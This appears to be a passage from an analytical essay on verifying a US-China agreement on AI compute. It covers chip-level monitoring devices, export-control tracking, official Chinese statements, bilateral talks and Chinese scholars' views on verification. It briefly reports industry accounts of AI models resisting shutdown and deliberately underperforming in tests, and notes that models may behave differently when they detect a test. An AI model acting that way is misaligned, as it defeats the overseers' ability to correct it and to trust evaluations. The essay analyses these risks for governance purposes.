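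A flexHEG could also enforce rules, such as stopping a training run above an agreed size or requiring a safety test before it continues. Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could be given the power to set these rules. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source so that every government can examine it. They are confident that some version is feasible, but concede that early ones may have to compromise on security. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) supports using flexHEGs to enforce a pause, but still calls them "conceptual".

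In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most, such as counters inside the chip that a state could not falsify, are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take eighteen months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. Devices beside the chips could arrive sooner because engineers could add some of them to existing hardware, including Huawei's.

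More money may come. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking Washington to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the statement as companies, according to Notebookcheck. The signatories asked for the means to slow down but did not call for a slowdown, and they did not mention China. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya doubts that the ability to verify would be enough to change governments' choices, but wants the research finished in case a crisis changes them.

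No hardware proposal removes the need for visits, because somebody has to install the devices, check them for tampering and count the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten follow the MIRI draft in starting with on-site inspectors, and they fall back on cutting the power where other checks leave doubt. A complete shutdown may be easiest to verify without learning secrets, since an inspector can confirm that a chip is off without knowing what it used to run. A rule that allowed a data centre to do some kinds of work but not others would require China to reveal much more.

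Baker and colleagues add three methods that rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and espionage. Governments could start using these soonest, but it is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

### Who builds the device?

China has already objected to one version of chip monitoring. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker chip designed for China to comply with American export controls. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and said American experts had disclosed that Nvidia could already locate its chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips had no "backdoors" that would let anyone access or control them remotely.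 A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, also denied that they contained kill switches or spyware, and argued that nobody should build such features because hackers would exploit them.

The regulator did not publish evidence that the H20 had these functions, and Beijing had a commercial reason to make buyers nervous, since it wants Chinese companies to use Chinese chips. But American lawmakers were asking for tracking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require location verification, a check that an exported chip is in the country where it is supposed to be. The draft allowed facility inspections, company attestations, or chips that answer a signal to show where they are, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia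 belongs, called the requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements.

The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. It is now close to passing. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Scott's approval was the last the measures needed to join the package, but Congress has yet to vote on it. Nvidia announced on 30 November, without waiting for the law, that specialist cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt software that can track their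 processors for American audits.

Such tracking is one-sided because the US government would write the rules, American companies would build the mechanism, and its main purpose would be to keep chips away from China. A device under an arms-control agreement would also be installed in American data centres, and engineers from both countries would take samples apart before either government relied on it. China's reaction to the H20 is strong evidence that it would reject tracking by a rival, but weak evidence about whether it would accept a device that both sides had vetted and that applied to both. There is no public sign that the US government has ever asked China to accept a device of that kind.

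Verification can in principle be separated from the power to disable a chip, but this is harder in practice. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a guarantee processor could block its chip unless the owner installed a firmware update every three months or so. Whoever controlled the updates could then disable the chip remotely, which is the capability the Chinese regulator accused Nvidia of building, so Beijing would presumably want a veto over the updates. Petrie and colleagues also expect US export controls, along with demand for better model security, to motivate much of the technology's development. That may be the quickest way to get working devices, but it would mean that China first encountered them as tools of American policy.

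Joint vetting also has limits. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single technique sufficient to show that a highly capable adversary had not altered a chip during design or manufacture, and such an alteration cannot be patched afterwards. They therefore avoid any processor that both sides would have to trust. Their approach is politically easier for Beijing to accept than attestation by an Nvidia chip, because Beijing would be trusting beam splitters and its own engineers' measurements.

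### When better monitoring means better spying

Most of this research rests on the hope, expressed in Harack's *AI Verification* (2026), that new tools could make agreements credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. Daley thinks the tools may also expose those secrets. He builds on Coe and Vaynman's argument that access which proves compliance can also expose weaknesses, and adds that AI makes the exposure harder to limit. A series of simple attestations might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst could combine these with satellite images, hiring and publications to estimate when a new model would be ready, and could reanalyze the stored data years later with better AI.

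Daley expects these fears to reinforce each other. A government that worries about what a rival could infer will hand over less data. The rival then becomes less sure that the first government is complying, and its domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which worries the first government more. Better analysis can detect more cheating, but it can also extract more secrets from the same data, so it could shrink the range of agreements that both governments would accept.

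He applies the argument to a weaker deal than a ceiling, in which each country would declare its large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them, without having to stop them. A country that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to take part, he writes, while the country behind might welcome the warning. By that reasoning, Washington could be more reluctant than Beijing.

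Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means that a monitoring system should separate information about compliance from everything else and let the inspected country verify what the other side collected, kept and disclosed. The hash-only taps attempt this for one channel, but Daley thinks no one has proven that any system could do it against a determined state. Such a system also couldn't restrict what intelligence agencies learn from other sources. He also wants independent teams to test claims that a country could evade the checks, under assumptions agreed in advance, so that opponents can't present every imaginable evasion as proof that verification is hopeless. Finally, he wants monitoring during a training run, with a quick procedure for challenges, because discovering a prohibited model after someone has trained and copied it is too late to serve as a warning.

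Finally, Daley proposes that the two countries start testing together before either government has fixed its position. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later went into the nuclear test ban's monitoring system. AI would need much shorter cycles, and Daley suggests they could begin as parallel national exercises or unofficial ones, in which engineers from both countries would measure what a device detects and what it leaks.

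## What have Chinese officials and analysts said and done?

Joint testing of the kind Daley proposes would need Beijing's permission, and Chinese leaders have talked about AI safety for years without saying whether they would give it. Evidence about their intentions comes from official speeches, talks with the United States, Chinese scholars and outside analysts. The speeches are the most authoritative of these sources but also the least detailed. Scholars are far more specific, though their writing does not commit the government to anything.

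### Speeches about control

In October 2023, China's Foreign Ministry published a Global AI Governance Initiative, which supported UN discussions about a new international institution to govern AI. In July 2025, alongside its action plan, the ministry renewed the call for "a widely recognized safety governance framework". Opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping urged countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", and asked for laws, "technological monitoring", early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes all three, along with about ten other statements by Chinese officials, institutions and scientists.

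"Technological monitoring" comes closest to verification. But Xi listed it with laws and emergency systems, which a government normally runs at home, and he did not say that foreigners would do any of the monitoring or that it would cover chips. None of the other passages that MIRI quotes mentions inspection, compute or access to data centres. MIRI wants a treaty with inspectors and was looking for encouraging statements, so it is very unlikely to have left out a Chinese offer to admit inspectors.

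The memo does support the narrower claim that parts of the Chinese state take loss of control seriously. In September 2026 TC260, the committee that sets China's cybersecurity and AI standards, wrote that AI showed a trend towards "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help build better ones. It asked whether the technology might develop beyond human control, and covered industry reports of models resisting shutdown and deliberately underperforming in tests. A standards committee has less reason than a diplomat to write for foreign approval. But a government that fears losing control of AI may still prefer to handle the danger through its own regulators.

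Chinese officials have also repeatedly favored the United Nations as the forum for AI rules. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang offered to help write "robust rules" under its framework. This preference fits China's record on chemical weapons, where it admits inspectors who answer to an international agency. It suggests that China would be reluctant to join a treaty run from Washington. China launched its World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai this year, but the United States would find it very hard to accept an inspectorate based there.

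### Two years of talks

American and Chinese officials have discussed AI in a series of meetings since 2024, and their results have been modest.

| Meeting | What the two governments agreed about AI | What either could check |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing specific | Nothing |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing, since each only stated its own policy |
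| Beijing summit, May 2026 | To start an official dialogue on AI | Whether the dialogue meets |
| New York and Washington, September 2026 | To exchange views on risks and benefits, and to open a channel for AI incidents | Nothing yet, since each would report its own incidents |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Nothing new in the Chinese account | Nothing |

Americans remember the Geneva talks as a failure. Singer's *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) describes the same mismatch between the delegations as McGuire does. MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) adds that the talks drifted into politics and trade, and that Tarun Chhabra, who later testified to the Senate for Anthropic, co-led the American team. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing gives a more positive account in Xiao, Sun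 and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), calling the meeting a "cautious but meaningful step" without mentioning a mismatch.

McGuire treats the Chinese delegation as a sign that Beijing wants chips more than safety. That may be right, but nobody reports that either side raised inspection in Geneva, so the episode doesn't show how China would respond to it. It does suggest that China might make safety commitments in return for concessions. Singer mentions a "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would ease export controls in return for stronger Chinese safety measures, and says it was rejected in 2024 and should be rejected again. It is unknown whether China would have accepted any checks in such a deal.

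The nuclear statement six months later is the most substantive result so far. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither government's restraint depended on the other's. Each thought it wise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, and the two negotiated only when and how to say so. Agreement was therefore easy, and neither side had to show the other anything. A limit on training would be different, because each government would give up something it wanted on the understanding that the other was doing the same.

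In February 2026, China and the United States both declined to sign a declaration on military AI at an international summit in Spain. Three months later, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to restart official talks on AI. According to Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, while the Chinese announcement gave no details (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start.

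In September, during trade talks in New York, Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng held what China's Commerce Ministry called the first dialogue on AI under the trade mechanism, China Central Television reported. Days later, after Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a standing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, and China called it an AI dialogue, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), is a few sentences long and does not mention chips or inspection.

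The incident channel could become more useful than it sounds. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that neither government has said what would count as an incident or what it would have to tell the other. But Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account affiliated with Chinese state television, suggested rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, and with what information, as well as an agreed response when a government fails to report. This is a stricter obligation than anything in the official statements, and the outlet had spoken to people involved in the Chinese negotiations. The channel would still rely on self-reporting, so if a Chinese laboratory lost control of a model and Beijing did not report it, Washington would have to find out through its own intelligence.

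It is unclear whether the new dialogue has met since September. Wallstreetcn reported that on 8 October Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning declined to say when it would meet or who would attend, and referred a reporter to the responsible department. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, a week before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the governments had announced no date by 17 November, and China's public summary had not listed Bessent's topics. A week later, a caption to Gilad Abiri's commentary in Caixin still described the next session as due that month.

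### Who has refused what?

In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the two countries should "strengthen communication and coordination" against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

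Trump may be more open to an arrangement with China alone. News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026) reports that he wants to work with Xi on safety rules, and BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails". Neither is a strong source, and Xinhua's account mentions no such agreement. If the leaders did agree on guardrails, they have not said what they are or how anyone would check them.

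The published accounts of these talks do not mention a proposal from either government for mutual verification of compute, and Bessent did not include it in his plans for November. American officials could have raised it privately, but there is no public record of China refusing it, so the claim that China would refuse is a prediction. China is known to have resisted two different things, the tracking of American chips that it suspected in the H20 case and the nuclear talks that it suspended over Taiwan.

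The American objection to global rules, by contrast, is public and comes from the president. Trump did not reject inspection itself, and a later administration could take another view. But for now, the United States would reject a worldwide agreement like the MIRI draft before China had to respond to it. Trump's opposition also makes Xi's appeals for cooperation less informative about what China would accept, because Xi can call for common rules without being asked to open a data centre to inspectors.

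### Chinese scholars on verification

Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, makes the clearest Chinese argument for verification. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) thinks the two countries should cooperate before they rebuild trust, although many people want the reverse. Cold War arms control used seismic monitoring, satellites and on-site inspections because neither side trusted the other, and Dong wants AI safety to work in a similar way.

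Dong proposes that third parties test models before release for dangerous abilities such as writing attack code. After release, AI systems would keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Cryptography would let an outsider confirm the records without seeing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Because a model may behave differently when it detects a test, Dong wants verification to be "continuous, independent and jointly designed", and wants its designers to assume that states will try to evade it.

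The essay never mentions chips or limits on training. A tamper-evident record of what a model did is similar to attestation, and engineers might use some of the same hardware for both. But Dong wants to know whether a particular model is safe, while verifying a compute treaty requires finding out whether anyone is training an undeclared model. A government could accept safety checks on every model it releases and still refuse to let anyone count its chips.

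Dong also explains why an American design would meet resistance. Dong argues that terms such as "frontier threshold" have become tools of industrial policy that protect American companies and make export controls look respectable. A ceiling measured in FLOP would raise the same suspicion if Washington chose the number. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai makes a similar point in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Cai favours exchanging incident reports and methods of testing models, but says China would not accept "being folded passively" into compliance frameworks that the United States alone defines. Cai also warns against using AI security to justify restrictions on cloud services and civilian AI, both of which many compute proposals would have to monitor.

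Sun Chenghao is more doubtful about verification itself, at least where AI involves nuclear weapons. In Xiao and colleagues, Sun writes that mutual transparency about strategic capabilities will be hard to achieve in the near term, and that verification problems and a lack of trust further complicate talks. Sun would start with less sensitive subjects. The same reasoning could easily apply to large data centres if the Chinese military came to depend on them.

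Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between prominent Chinese and Western scientists, came closer to addressing compute. In Venice in September 2024, they called for research on ways to verify safety claims while protecting secrets, and suggested that such methods might later let states check each other's declarations of large training runs. Such checks would fall far short of a ceiling on compute, but they would require some of the same technology.

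It is hard to say how much this reveals about the government. Concordia AI cautions that the scholars it quotes do not speak for the state, though they help shape the debate in China. Their ideas sometimes resemble later policy. In May, Xiao Qian, deputy director of Dong's centre, recommended a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents, and they agreed on one in September. But Bessent also wanted the channel, so Xiao's advice may have made no difference.

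Xiao's account suggests that Beijing may not have a settled position on network taps or guarantee processors. Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that Beijing has not publicly set out a clear agenda or specific objectives for the dialogue, and has left the United States to shape much of it. Xiao also describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where companies and universities understand the most advanced systems but officials make the decisions. Beijing could also have decided against both technologies and seen no reason to announce it.

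Dong's essay appeared on a Tsinghua website, which suggests that Chinese academics are free to argue for verification in public. It is weaker evidence of what the people who would have to agree to verification think. Coe and Vaynman expect resistance to inspection where the military or the security services control the sites, and officers in those services seldom publish their objections. The scholars who attend international meetings are also likely to be those who most favour cooperation.

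Contact between Chinese and American experts is also under strain. Tsinghua's centre and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds of Track II talks on AI since October 2019, bringing together scholars, former officials and other non-officials. But Xiao reports that researchers from the two countries have fewer chances to meet, and that some worry taking part could cause trouble with future travel. Engineers who tried to build a verification device together would face more suspicion than scholars discussing terminology.

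### Why outside analysts want less

Several analysts who favour talking to China do not want an arms-control agreement, at least for now. Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, proposes narrow talks about how to test models for extreme risks. He thinks such talks have a better chance than in 2024 because China now does more of this testing itself. Shanghai AI Lab has run its own tests, and a co-founder of Anthropic said the results were similar to his company's. Singer would limit what each side shares to avoid giving away intellectual property or knowledge useful for making weapons. He considers a grand bargain on AI competition unrealistic and undesirable.

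MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, are stricter and don't want the dialogue to be a negotiation. Each country would describe how it finds and reduces particular risks, and neither would make its safety measures conditional on the other's. They would leave export controls off the agenda and discuss how to make open-source models more secure without pressing China to restrict them. Red lines and limits on releasing models might come later, once the two sides had rebuilt a minimum of trust. On this point they ask for less than McGuire, who wants the talks to produce constraints on both countries.

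Concordia AI is more hopeful about the talks, which it thinks could lead to "more substantive breakthroughs". It doesn't take a position on verification.

Dong disagrees with MacCarthy and Schonander, who wrote for Brookings, about whether verification or confidence should come first. Dong wants the two countries to build the means of verification while they still distrust each other, because those means would reduce the need for trust. MacCarthy and Schonander want confidence first, because demanding concessions could wreck a new and fragile dialogue. The 2024 Geneva talks, which stalled when the delegations arrived with different aims, give their view some support. Their approach has also matched what the governments have been willing to do so far.

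If each country acts on its own and neither has to prove anything, the talks could go well for years without showing whether China would accept verification. A small request would reveal more, such as asking both governments to let outside experts repeat a safety test on one model from each country. Dong's proposals point towards such a test, which would not require anyone to count chips. A Chinese refusal would strengthen the sceptics' case considerably, while acceptance would show only that Beijing would tolerate checks on a model it had chosen to present.
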